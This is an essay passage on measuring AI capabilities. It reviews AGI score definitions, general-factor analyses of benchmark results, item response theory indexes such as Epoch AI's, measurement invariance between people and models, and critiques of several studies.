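Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare AI with one such group. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory as a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning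 and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities and leave out physical ones such as touch and movement. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
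| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could reliably learn from recent experience. For example, the tests require a system to recall the plot of a film the user showed it last weekend, or the items on a shopping list. Both models can retrieve much of what they learned in training, but they lose points on retrieval because they make things up.

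This list's designers openly return to the human yardstick because they regard humans as the only existing example of general intelligence. But a list that suits people may not suit machines. Zhou and colleagues say in their preprint that working memory and processing speed are not very informative about AI systems, yet the two together make up a fifth of the AGI score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a question that measures a person's memory may measure something else in a machine, and that the theory's success with people can't rule that out.

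Even in people, intelligence doesn't require every ability on the list. A well-educated adult who has been blind from birth would lose most of the points for vision, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence.

A list of human abilities suits the purpose of Hendrycks and colleagues, which is to define human-level AI. But their score stops at the level of an educated adult, so it can show how far AI falls short of people but never that AI is ahead. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, and a system that was better at mathematics would score no higher there. A system far better than people at nine abilities and useless at the tenth would get 90 out of 100.

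ADeLe's list of abilities is less centered on humans. Its designers drew on research into animals and AI as well as people, and they didn't assume that abilities go together in machines as they do in people. But they did require every dimension to be understandable to people and relevant to a wide range of human activities. The list would therefore leave out an ability that people have no concept of, such as picking up the patterns, invisible to people, that image classifiers use. The list still depends on human standards, but this does much less harm, because a machine's lead or deficit on a listed ability is real even if the list is incomplete.

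Google DeepMind released its own cognitive framework in March 2026. The ADeLe Team considers it similar to the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues but better grounded, and says it uses a different theoretical classification of abilities. The team argues that both lack general scales, meaning demand levels that apply to any task, and so can't predict well how a system will do on new tasks. The team has an interest in making this criticism because it wants people to adopt ADeLe. But without demand levels, someone who knows that GPT-5 has 7 points out of 10 for reasoning still doesn't know which reasoning problems it can solve.

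### What an average hides

GPT-5's total of 57 combines very uneven scores. A system that scored 5.7 points on every ability would have the same total, but it would be much worse at mathematics and, unlike GPT-5, would remember what its user told it the day before.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally to reward breadth. That is sensible, but so are other weightings. Someone who thinks a mind must be able to learn from experience might give memory storage 30% of the weight and divide the rest equally, which would lower GPT-5's score to 44%. Someone who wants help with essays and homework might count only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, which would give GPT-5 90%. So the claim that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI depends on the choice of weights as well as on the model's abilities.

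The size of the gap also means little because some points may be harder to gain than others. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and completely fixing memory storage would add only 10 more, but nobody knows whether those 10 would be easier to gain than the previous 30.

But we can rank GPT-5 above GPT-4 without choosing weights. GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 because it is ahead on seven abilities in the table and level on the other three. Some averages would hide this result. The geometric mean, for example, would be zero for both models, because both score zero on memory storage.

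Reporting the profile instead of the total only partly avoids the problem, because each ability is itself an average. In reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other minds, half marks for induction, and no marks for adapting to rules that it had to infer from feedback. It was therefore below educated adults in reasoning overall, but not in several of the skills that make up the total. Someone could keep splitting the abilities until every entry was a single question. The profile would then contain no averages, but it could no longer be used to predict performance on new questions.

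ADeLe's curves suggest where to stop dividing abilities. In attention, models succeed at nearly everything up to a certain level of difficulty and then quickly start to fail, so one number summarises the ability well. In knowledge of the social sciences, the curves are much flatter because models miss some easy questions and answer some hard ones, so one number is less useful. Similarly, if models that are strong in one ability are nearly always strong in the others, a single number will predict almost as much as 18 separate scores, and there will be little reason to keep the longer list.

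## Do the abilities of AI systems rise and fall together?

If the AI model that is best at mathematics is usually also the best at law, programming and reading, a single overall score loses little information, because most ways of weighting these abilities will rank models in much the same order. If models that excel at mathematics are often poor at law, comparing them on each ability separately is safer.

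Correlations between abilities also determine how often one profile dominates another. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two abilities rise and fall exactly in step, and a correlation of 0 means that a high score on one doesn't help predict the score on the other. The table shows the chance that one of two randomly chosen models is ahead of the other on every ability, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that every pair of abilities has the same correlation.

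| Correlation | Three abilities | Ten abilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 18% |
| 0.75 | 65% | 40% |

So dominance, which is very rare with ten unrelated abilities, happens in two pairs out of five when their correlation is 0.75.

### The general factor in people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and have since found it in many sets of tests and many populations. Spearman attributed it to a single general intelligence, which he called g.

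One way to measure the strength of the pattern is principal component analysis. It looks for the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people, and this sum is the first component. If there are n tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

With ten unrelated tests, the share is only 10%, because no sum does better than a single test. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 55%. (Psychologists also use factor analysis, which first sets aside the part of each score that is peculiar to one test.)

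In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports that the first component typically captures 40 to 60% of the variation between people. For ten equally correlated tests, that means a correlation of about 0.33 to 0.56 between any two. Different sets of tests give nearly the same general factor, with correlations above 0.95, and the factor helps predict people's education, job performance and health. But the factor leaves roughly half of the variation unexplained, so two people with the same general score can still differ a good deal on individual tests.

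Howard Gardner, whose theory Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw on, denied in 1983 that there is one general ability. He proposed several separate intelligences, including linguistic, logical, musical and bodily ones. But scores on linguistic and logical tests are correlated, which they should not be if those two intelligences were independent. Gardner could reply that all written tests require some verbal and logical skill. This reply is stronger for musical and bodily skill, which ordinary mental tests mostly leave out. For the abilities those tests do cover, the positive manifold is good evidence against him. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, from which Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities, keeps the most plausible part of his view, that there are distinct broad abilities, but places them below a general one.

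However, a general factor may summarise test scores without causing them, just as a share index summarises share prices without moving them. There may be no single thing in the brain behind g. Krakauer cites the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who argued in 1916 that correlations can come from overlaps between tests. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent processes, and each test uses a random 60 of them. Any two tests will share about 36 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 0.6, even though there may be no process that all the tests use. Other psychologists think that separate abilities help each other develop, as reading improves vocabulary.

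### One factor in the benchmark scores

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two early attempts. In one, from 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 34 tasks and found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). These factors were themselves correlated, as broad abilities are in people, so finding three doesn't rule out a general factor. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. However, the sample of models was small, and the three factors fitted the data less well than social scientists normally require.

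In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and cut them to 591, largely by removing near-copies. They tried to group the benchmarks by human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. They got one with a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. They preferred to call the general factor "general achievement" rather than "general intelligence" because they found little sign of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, which psychologists call fluid intelligence.

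Newer and larger collections of scores show much the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. All ten benchmarks were strongly related to it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, sorted benchmarks into categories such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, and compared how models ranked on each pair of benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a model that beats another on one mathematics benchmark will also beat it on a second about 80% of the time, and on a coding benchmark about 75% of the time.

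The gap between 80% and 75% is surprisingly small. Kearns points out that if mathematics benchmarks correlate no better with one another than with history quizzes, researchers have little reason to say that they measure mathematical ability specifically. In Epoch AI's figures, mathematics benchmarks do correlate slightly better with one another, but the figures still suggest that a model's rank on one of them mostly reflects how good the model is overall.

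This supports using one overall measure, and it is why Epoch AI combines benchmarks into a single capabilities index. But the strength of the factor depends on the tests. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures only about half the variance. This lower figure may be because its benchmarks are unusually varied. They include tests of understanding videos, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio.

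### What one number leaves out

The same analysis found a second component, which was only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at tasks such as operating a computer and simulated office work, and low if they are good at understanding videos and solving very hard mathematics problems. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore calls the component "Claudiness", and thinks it reflects Anthropic's focus on models that can do long coding tasks on their own.

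An earlier study, *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025), found clearer signs that a single score is not enough. It analysed 3,792 models on six benchmarks. All six were strongly related to one general factor, but that factor alone fitted the data poorly. Among models with the same general ability, those that did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, whose questions many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Some of these questions are about health, so the pattern matters to someone choosing a model to give health advice, but a single score wouldn't show it. On a newer leaderboard, with 1,543 models and harder benchmarks, one factor fitted better but still imperfectly.

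An overall ranking of models is still useful despite these two results. Claudiness is much smaller than the general component, and Federiakin found that the general factor remained strong after he accounted for the extra patterns. But the smaller components can matter a lot when two models are close overall, as the best models often are.

### Why the scores move together

Epoch AI describes two kinds of world that could produce these correlations. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and must be improved separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

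In either world, it would be reasonable to rank today's models by one number, but only for tasks like those in the benchmarks. A high overall score is a good reason to expect success on a new kind of task only in the deep world, because in the contingent world nobody may have done the work needed for that task.

Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though such training could still improve performance on other tasks. More evidence could come from giving models an unusual test and checking whether their scores follow the general factor.

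Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this by adapting three old psychological tests for ten models. In one, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens while trying not to reopen empty ones. In another, the test-taker sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. In the third, Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out the missing item in a pattern. The models' combined scores correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, as we would expect in the deep world. But for the picture version of Raven's matrices alone, the correlation was only 0.09. Ten models are too few to settle the question, and these tests are so well known that the models' training data will have included descriptions of them.

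Some correlations arise because two things both increase with time. Among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet know more words because they tend to be older. Among ten-year-olds, most of this correlation disappears. AI models also improve with time, and one set of scores that Epoch AI uses covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). The newer of two models released that far apart will score higher on almost any test.

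Krakauer checked how much of the general factor comes from this trend. For 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variance. When he removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark, its share fell to 77%, and all the correlations were still positive. The trend therefore explains part of the general factor, but probably not most of it. It also makes comparing the models' figure with the 40 to 60% found in people misleading, because a sample that mixed toddlers with adults would also show a much larger general factor than usual.

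### Is the general factor just model size?

Kearns argues that the general factor in AI largely reflects model size. Larger models tend to do better on most tasks, so a statistical method for finding what the scores have in common may simply be measuring size.

To test this, Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. Using a standard factor analysis, Kearns found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. This figure isn't comparable with the 75% in the analysis of 156 models, which is a share of the total variance. Models with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, tended to score higher on the dominant factor.

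But the results support a weaker claim than Kearns makes. Size accounted for less than half (about 47%) of the differences between models on the dominant factor, and in Ilić and Gignac's study it accounted for only 25%. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about as high as correlations between mental tests in people.

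Kearns's preferred analysis replaces the dominant factor with two large factors and a smaller one. Unlike the standard analysis, it includes model size and allows for scores that rise along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. When Kearns kept the curve but left out size, the three main factors barely changed. They accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance without size, compared with 41%, 36% and 14% with it. So the curve, rather than size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

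Even if size explained the whole factor, abilities would still rise and fall together, so one number would still rank models well. Kearns's argument matters more for claiming that models have a general ability in addition to being large, or for predicting what happens when developers improve models without making them bigger.

Even after correcting for date or size, scores could be correlated for other reasons. Krakauer notes that developers train language models on overlapping collections of internet text, so a model that learns more from this text may improve at law, history and programming at once. Developers also know which benchmarks people will use and work to raise their scores on them. A company with more money and staff can do this for every popular benchmark, which would make the scores move together even in the contingent world.

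The number of models in these studies can also be misleading, because many models on public leaderboards are modified versions of the same few originals. The 4,576 models on the leaderboard that Kearns used had only 64 distinct architectures. Thousands of near-copies provide much less independent evidence than thousands of people would.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has passed its peak. He divided models into four periods and analysed each separately, using benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

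| Period | Number of models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He thinks the factor was strongest when the major developers were all building larger models and training them on more data, and that it weakened as they began to specialise. The last period starts with the arrival of reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. These models did especially well on hard mathematics but had a smaller lead on simpler tasks.

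This story is plausible, but the 64% is almost no evidence for it. With four models and four benchmarks, even random scores would give a first component that explains around 60% of the variance. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't test the last period for statistical significance, and he calls the results provisional because the samples are small.

The earlier fall is better evidence. When Krakauer added a benchmark of graduate-level science, the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. He regards this as a real divergence between models, because the passage of time can't explain much of the correlation among models released within a few months of each other.

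The fall in correlations could also have come from the tests. Between those two periods, the average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80%. As models approach the top of a test, the differences between them shrink, and luck on a few questions affects their ranking more. Correlations will then fall even if the underlying abilities still move together. Krakauer himself points out that a benchmark becomes useless for this kind of analysis once nearly every model does well on it.

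He did not find a statistically significant second factor in any period he could test. The analysis of 156 models, published well after reasoning models arrived, also found only one factor. A sample that large presumably includes many weak models as well as strong ones, which would raise the correlations, so this result doesn't rule out that abilities diverge among the best models. But it is evidence against the idea that the general factor has collapsed.

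Krakauer also claims that, beneath the general factor, progress in one ability comes at the expense of another. After he removed the general factor from the scores on the five benchmarks, the remaining variations had an average correlation of −0.24. But arithmetic alone would produce almost exactly this figure, even without any trade-off. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the factor, so removing it was much like subtracting each model's own average from its scores. A model can't be above its own average on every test, so the differences tend to be negatively correlated. With five equally variable tests, their average correlation has to be −0.25.

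Models that did better at competition mathematics than their general ability would predict also tended to do better than predicted at graduate-level science. The same was true of school mathematics and programming. This could mean that solving hard problems and carrying out routine steps are partly separate abilities in AI, though the evidence comes from only 19 models.

### Ranking models is not ranking models against people

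All these studies look for a general factor among AI models. If there is one, it can help rank the models, but it doesn't show how any of them compare with people. An invented example with three models and three people shows why.

| | Calculation | Planning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 60 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 75 | 35 |
| Model 3 | 95 | 55 |
| Person 1 | 50 | 60 |
| Person 2 | 60 | 70 |
| Person 3 | 70 | 80 |

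Calculation and planning have a correlation of exactly 1 among the models, and also among the people, so a single score is enough to rank either group on both abilities. But Model 3 is better than every person at calculation and worse than every person at planning, so whether it ranks above or below them depends on how much weight each ability gets. Across all six models and people, the correlation between the two abilities is very close to zero.

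A factor analysis of models uses only the differences between models, so it can miss some of the largest differences between models and people. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories. If every model in a sample scores zero on a test, the test can't correlate with any other, and researchers have to leave it out of the analysis. The general factor could then look very strong even though all the models lacked an ability that nearly all people have. A test on which every model got full marks would also have to be left out, even if the models were far better at it than people.

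There is some direct evidence that models and people have trouble with different things. Haznitrama and colleagues gave the box-searching and card-sorting tests to 11 young adults and the ten models, using easier and harder versions in text and pictures. In the box-searching test, people mostly made mistakes because they forgot which boxes they had opened, and they made few when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had such a record, but several still scored close to zero on the harder picture version. People largely found the same versions of the two tests hardest, with a median correlation of 0.79 between one person and another. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro correlated with people about as strongly as people did with each other. For the other eight models, the correlation with people was close to zero or negative.

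## Can people and AI systems be placed on the same scale?

To compare an AI model with a person, researchers need a scale that covers both. Psychologists build such scales with item response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimate test-takers' abilities and test difficulties together. These methods don't require everyone to take the same test. If Ann and Bob answered different questions but Carol answered some of each, Carol's results show whether Bob's questions were harder than Ann's.

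Epoch AI's capabilities index works this way, with AI models as test-takers and whole benchmarks in place of questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula behind it. If a model has capability C, and a benchmark has difficulty D and slope a, the model's expected score is

σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast scores rise around that point.

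Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60, so its expected score on WinoGrande is 1/(1 + e^(−1.6)), or about 83%. GPT-5, at 2.65, should get 93%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65, GPT-5 should get 50% whatever the slope. GPT-4 should get 26% if the slope is 1, but only 1.5% if the slope is 4. A steep benchmark therefore separates models near its own level well, but not models that are all far above it or all far below it.

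In practice, researchers know the scores and have to estimate the other numbers. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit them. On the benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation. They acknowledge that using benchmark averages instead of answers to individual questions has a drawback. If someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves, it counts twice, even though the answers are the same.

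The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. For its public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes GPT-5's number 15% higher. On the original scale, it is over a third higher.

The formula also makes the strong assumption that expected scores rise with C on every benchmark, so whichever of two test-takers has the higher C should do better on all of them. This is roughly true of many pairs of AI models, but it may not hold when one of the test-takers is a person.

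### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance for two groups if test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of success on each question, regardless of their group. In the formula, each benchmark then has the same difficulty and slope for everybody. A wordy arithmetic problem lacks invariance between native speakers and people learning the language, because for the learners it partly measures reading.

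Similarly, a logic puzzle can measure reasoning in people and recall in a language model. Most people have never seen the puzzle and have to work it out, while the model may have read the solution during training. Suppose such puzzles have a difficulty of 1 for anyone who has to work them out, with a slope of 1. A test-taker with a reasoning ability of 0 should solve 27% of them. If a model with the same reasoning ability solves 88% because it remembers many of the answers, a researcher who applies the formula correctly will still estimate its reasoning ability at 3 instead of 0.

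Researchers can look for this by changing the names and numbers in the puzzles. Test-takers who reason should do about as well as before, while those who remember the answers should do worse. Researchers can also check whether some questions are unusually hard for one group, given how its members do on the rest of the test. Psychologists call this pattern differential item functioning.

But these statistical checks only detect differences that vary from question to question. If every question were two units easier for models than for people, the scores would be the same as if the models were two units more able. To rule that out, researchers need independent evidence that at least a few questions are equally difficult for both groups.

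### Adding people to the index

*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, was the first attempt to add people to the index. The lab collected published human scores, sorted them into tiers such as "average human" and "domain expert", and treated each tier like another AI model. When the lab included all 38 benchmarks, average humans ranked above the experts.

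Part of the reason was missing data. The average humans had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but used to be hard for AI models, while experts had taken hard science tests. The formula based difficulty largely on how models did, so the average humans got a lot of credit for doing well on the common-sense tests. When the lab assumed that experts would get full marks on tests where average humans got over 90%, most of the expert tiers moved back above the average humans.

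The other problem is that people and models find different things hard, which more data would not solve. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Highly skilled people from other fields scored 22% on its hardest part, below the 25% expected from guessing. Science and engineering graduates scored 98% on ARC-AGI, the original puzzle set from which ARC-AGI-3 descends. Many models have done well on GPQA and badly on ARC-AGI. No single C fits these models, because their GPQA scores imply a higher C than the graduates have and their ARC-AGI scores imply a lower one.

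The lab therefore removed eight benchmarks that people find easy: ARC-AGI, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, TriviaQA, VPCT and WinoGrande. The tiers then came out in the expected order.

| Tier or model | Estimated capability |
| --- | --- |
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
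| Top performer | 4.53 |

This scale is reasonable for technical and scientific questions, and the lab doesn't claim it measures anything else. It would be badly biased as a comparison of overall intelligence, because the lab put everyone on one scale by leaving out tests on which people did well. The top performers' position is also uncertain because it is based on only two scores of 90%, one from a mathematics student with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad and one from a leading player on GeoBench, a geography test.

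### Four abilities instead of one

In September 2026 the lab published a new version with four abilities, nine human tiers and the easy benchmarks put back. The formula for the expected score is now, in essence,

g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + a₃c₃ + a₄c₄ − d).

The four c's are the test-taker's abilities, and the a's measure how much the benchmark depends on each one. The number d is the weighted total needed for a middling score, and g is the score from guessing alone, such as 0.25 on a test with four options. A person with a high c₁ and a low c₂ can now score higher than a model on ARC-AGI and lower on GPQA.

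The lab let the data determine the four abilities and then named each one after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Ability | Benchmarks that define it | Best AI models compared with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles (ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT) | Probably above average humans, near skilled generalists, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, and the chemistry and biology parts of WMDP | Above all nine tiers |
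| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks (SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index, GBAEval) | About level with skilled generalists |
| "Legacy QA" | Older question-answering tests (OpenBookQA, BoolQ) | Below people, but no recent top model has taken the main tests |

The result for science is the clearest. On WMDP's chemistry questions, the best model scored 81% and people with PhDs in the field scored 43%. On the hardest part of GPQA, the best model scored 95% and experts scored 81%. The lab thinks these tests reward broad knowledge of a field more than the ability to do science. If so, they lack invariance, because a chemist may still be better at chemistry than a model that remembers more of the textbook.

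Four abilities predict the scores much better than one. The lab in effect hid each score in turn and checked how probable each version made the true value. The logarithms of these probabilities added up to about 1,000 more for the version with four abilities than for the version with one, with a standard error of 33 on the difference. This is strong evidence that one number is too few for this collection of tests. But only about 50 of the scores come from people, so most of the improvement is probably in predicting AI models' scores.

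The positions of the human tiers are much less certain. Only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and repeated runs of the program gave different answers until the lab added two assumptions. One is that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. The other is that the human tiers follow a set order, so experts, for example, must be at least as good as skilled generalists at everything.

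The ordering is plausible, but some of the results seem to depend on it. None of the experts in the lab's data took any of the three benchmarks that define fluid intelligence, so the finding that experts are still ahead of AI there seems to come mostly from the generalists' high scores and the assumption that experts would do at least as well. No tier has a score on the three benchmarks that define agentic capabilities, so the lab had to infer people's positions from other tests, such as OSWorld, a computer-use test on which generalists scored 72%.

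Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently from the other six. In those four runs, the best models are still below the average human in fluid intelligence but are about to overtake every tier in agentic capabilities. Both groups of runs fit the scores equally well, so we can't tell from the data which is right.

The lab's two versions also give different results. In the first, AI overtook domain experts on technical and scientific questions in 2025, while in the second, every model since 2023 is above all the human tiers in science. The lab reclassified some of the human data between versions, moving the Olympiad gold medallist from "top performer" to "domain expert". The scores listed for the committee of experts on finance and law tests are the rates at which experts agreed with each other, not their results on the tests. The lab acknowledges that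 it needs better human data, and its work has not been peer reviewed.

The new version also assumes measurement invariance, meaning that each benchmark has the same difficulty and draws on the same abilities for people and for models, without testing it. The lab could allow separate difficulties for people and check whether the predictions improved, but 50 human scores are far too few for that. For now, the new version's best-supported result is that people and models have different strengths. Its estimates of the gap on each ability should carry much less weight.

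### A paper that declares the tests incompatible

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, goes further and argues that human ability tests can't measure language models at all. The paper uses questions based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which also supplied the list of abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. It scores each answer twice, once on whether it exactly matches the expected answer and once on whether another AI model judges that it contains the right idea. Across 1,800 answers, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.175, which Reddy takes as a sign of "a fundamental category error".

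A simpler explanation is that exact matching is a bad way to mark answers written in full sentences. In Reddy's example, a model asked for the capital of France replies in a full sentence that it is Paris and gets no points, because the expected answer was the single word "Paris". A teacher would mark that reply as correct, so the example shows that the marking scheme needs changing, not that the question is unsuitable for machines.

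Other results suggest a fault in the scoring. On general knowledge questions, every model got 100% by exact matching, but the judge gave them only 25% to 62%. The judge's scores should have been at least as high, because an answer identical to the expected one must contain the right idea. The paper's abstract also contradicts itself, first putting exact-match accuracy on these questions near zero and then at 100%. The answer about Paris would have scored zero by exact matching, so it can't illustrate a result in which every answer scored full marks.

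The IQ scores are no more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash gets 121 and Claude Opus 4.1 gets 115, although Opus scored at least as high on all four abilities under both scoring methods. A second IQ calculation gives Gemini 2.5 Flash a score of 81. The paper gives the number of models as nine, but it lists Gemini 3 Pro Preview twice and reports results for eight.

Reddy presents several of the arguments as theorems. "Theorem 1" states that the general factor in language models depends on their training data, architecture, prompts and how they split text, and has nothing in common with the general factor in people. Reddy offers no proof, and people can still compare quantities that have different causes, such as the speeds of birds and aeroplanes.

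The "Impossibility Theorem" calculates the probability that eight models would all get full marks on 50 questions by chance. The result, about 1 in 10¹²⁰, is correct if each answer has an independent 50% chance of being right. But the same calculation would give the same probability for eight adults all getting full marks on 50 easy sums, which adults can do. The calculation rules out guessing, but it doesn't show whether the models knew the answers or the scoring program was broken.

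Another proposition is that one mind can't fully evaluate another that works on different principles. This is also stated without proof, and the word "fully" makes it easy to accept, because a comparison rarely needs a full evaluation. A chess player who loses every game to a computer knows the computer is better at chess without understanding how its program works.

So none of these theorems proves anything about measurement. The worry behind the paper is still serious, but there are better ways to investigate it. For example, researchers could give people and models the same questions and check whether the same ones are hard for both. Haznitrama and colleagues did this on a small scale, and the results were discouraging for most models.

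How much measurement invariance matters depends on what a test is for. Hendrycks and colleagues use human tests as a checklist of what AI can do, and a checklist needs fair conditions and sensible marking. Measurement invariance is essential when someone treats a score as evidence of a deeper ability, such as reasoning, that should carry over to new tasks.

### Does the gap have a size?

Even if people and machines belonged on one scale, the distances between scores might mean nothing. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point rise on its index should be equally "impressive" whether it starts from 100 or 140. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability can support such a claim.

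The size of the steps comes from the S-shaped curve, which Ho and colleagues chose. They also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores equally well. The table shows the capabilities each shape would give four models on a single benchmark, with the first step set to 1 in both cases.

| Score | Capability from the S-shaped curve | Capability from the straight line |
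| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 88% | 2 | 1.65 |
| 95% | 3 | 1.96 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. But the last step is as large as the first on one scale and less than a third as large on the other, so the scores alone can't show whether progress was steady or slowing.

The difference would be smaller on the full index, because a model near the top of one benchmark is usually in the middle of another. Lewis accepts that switching curves would not change the overall results much. A bigger problem is that the formula uses the same shape of curve for every benchmark, only stretched or shifted. Lewis sees no good reason to expect benchmarks to share a shape. If each can have its own, the scores determine only the order of the models.

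Researchers could try to avoid this by collecting questions that all have the same slope. One extra unit of ability would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question, which gives the unit a real meaning. But Lewis points out that the unit would measure success at answering those questions. Treating it as a unit of mathematical ability, or of intelligence, would require a further assumption that researchers can't check with the test.

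IQ has the same weakness. Test designers rank people by their scores and then spread the ranks along a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the designers defined it that way, not because anyone has found that the two differences in intelligence are the same size.

Some evidence also counts against Epoch AI's claim that equal steps are equally impressive. Lewis quotes an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may have been twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Many people had the opposite impression. Ho and colleagues suggest that the data on older models may be too sparse, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable. Either explanation could be right, but we can't determine from the scale alone whether people's impressions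 or the estimates were wrong.

The choice of tests may affect how fast AI appears to improve. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. Lewis notes that many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which were the strengths of the new reasoning models, so some of the acceleration may come from the tests chosen. Lewis calls the evidence for this "far from conclusive", but the possibility is hard to rule out.

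### Measuring in minutes

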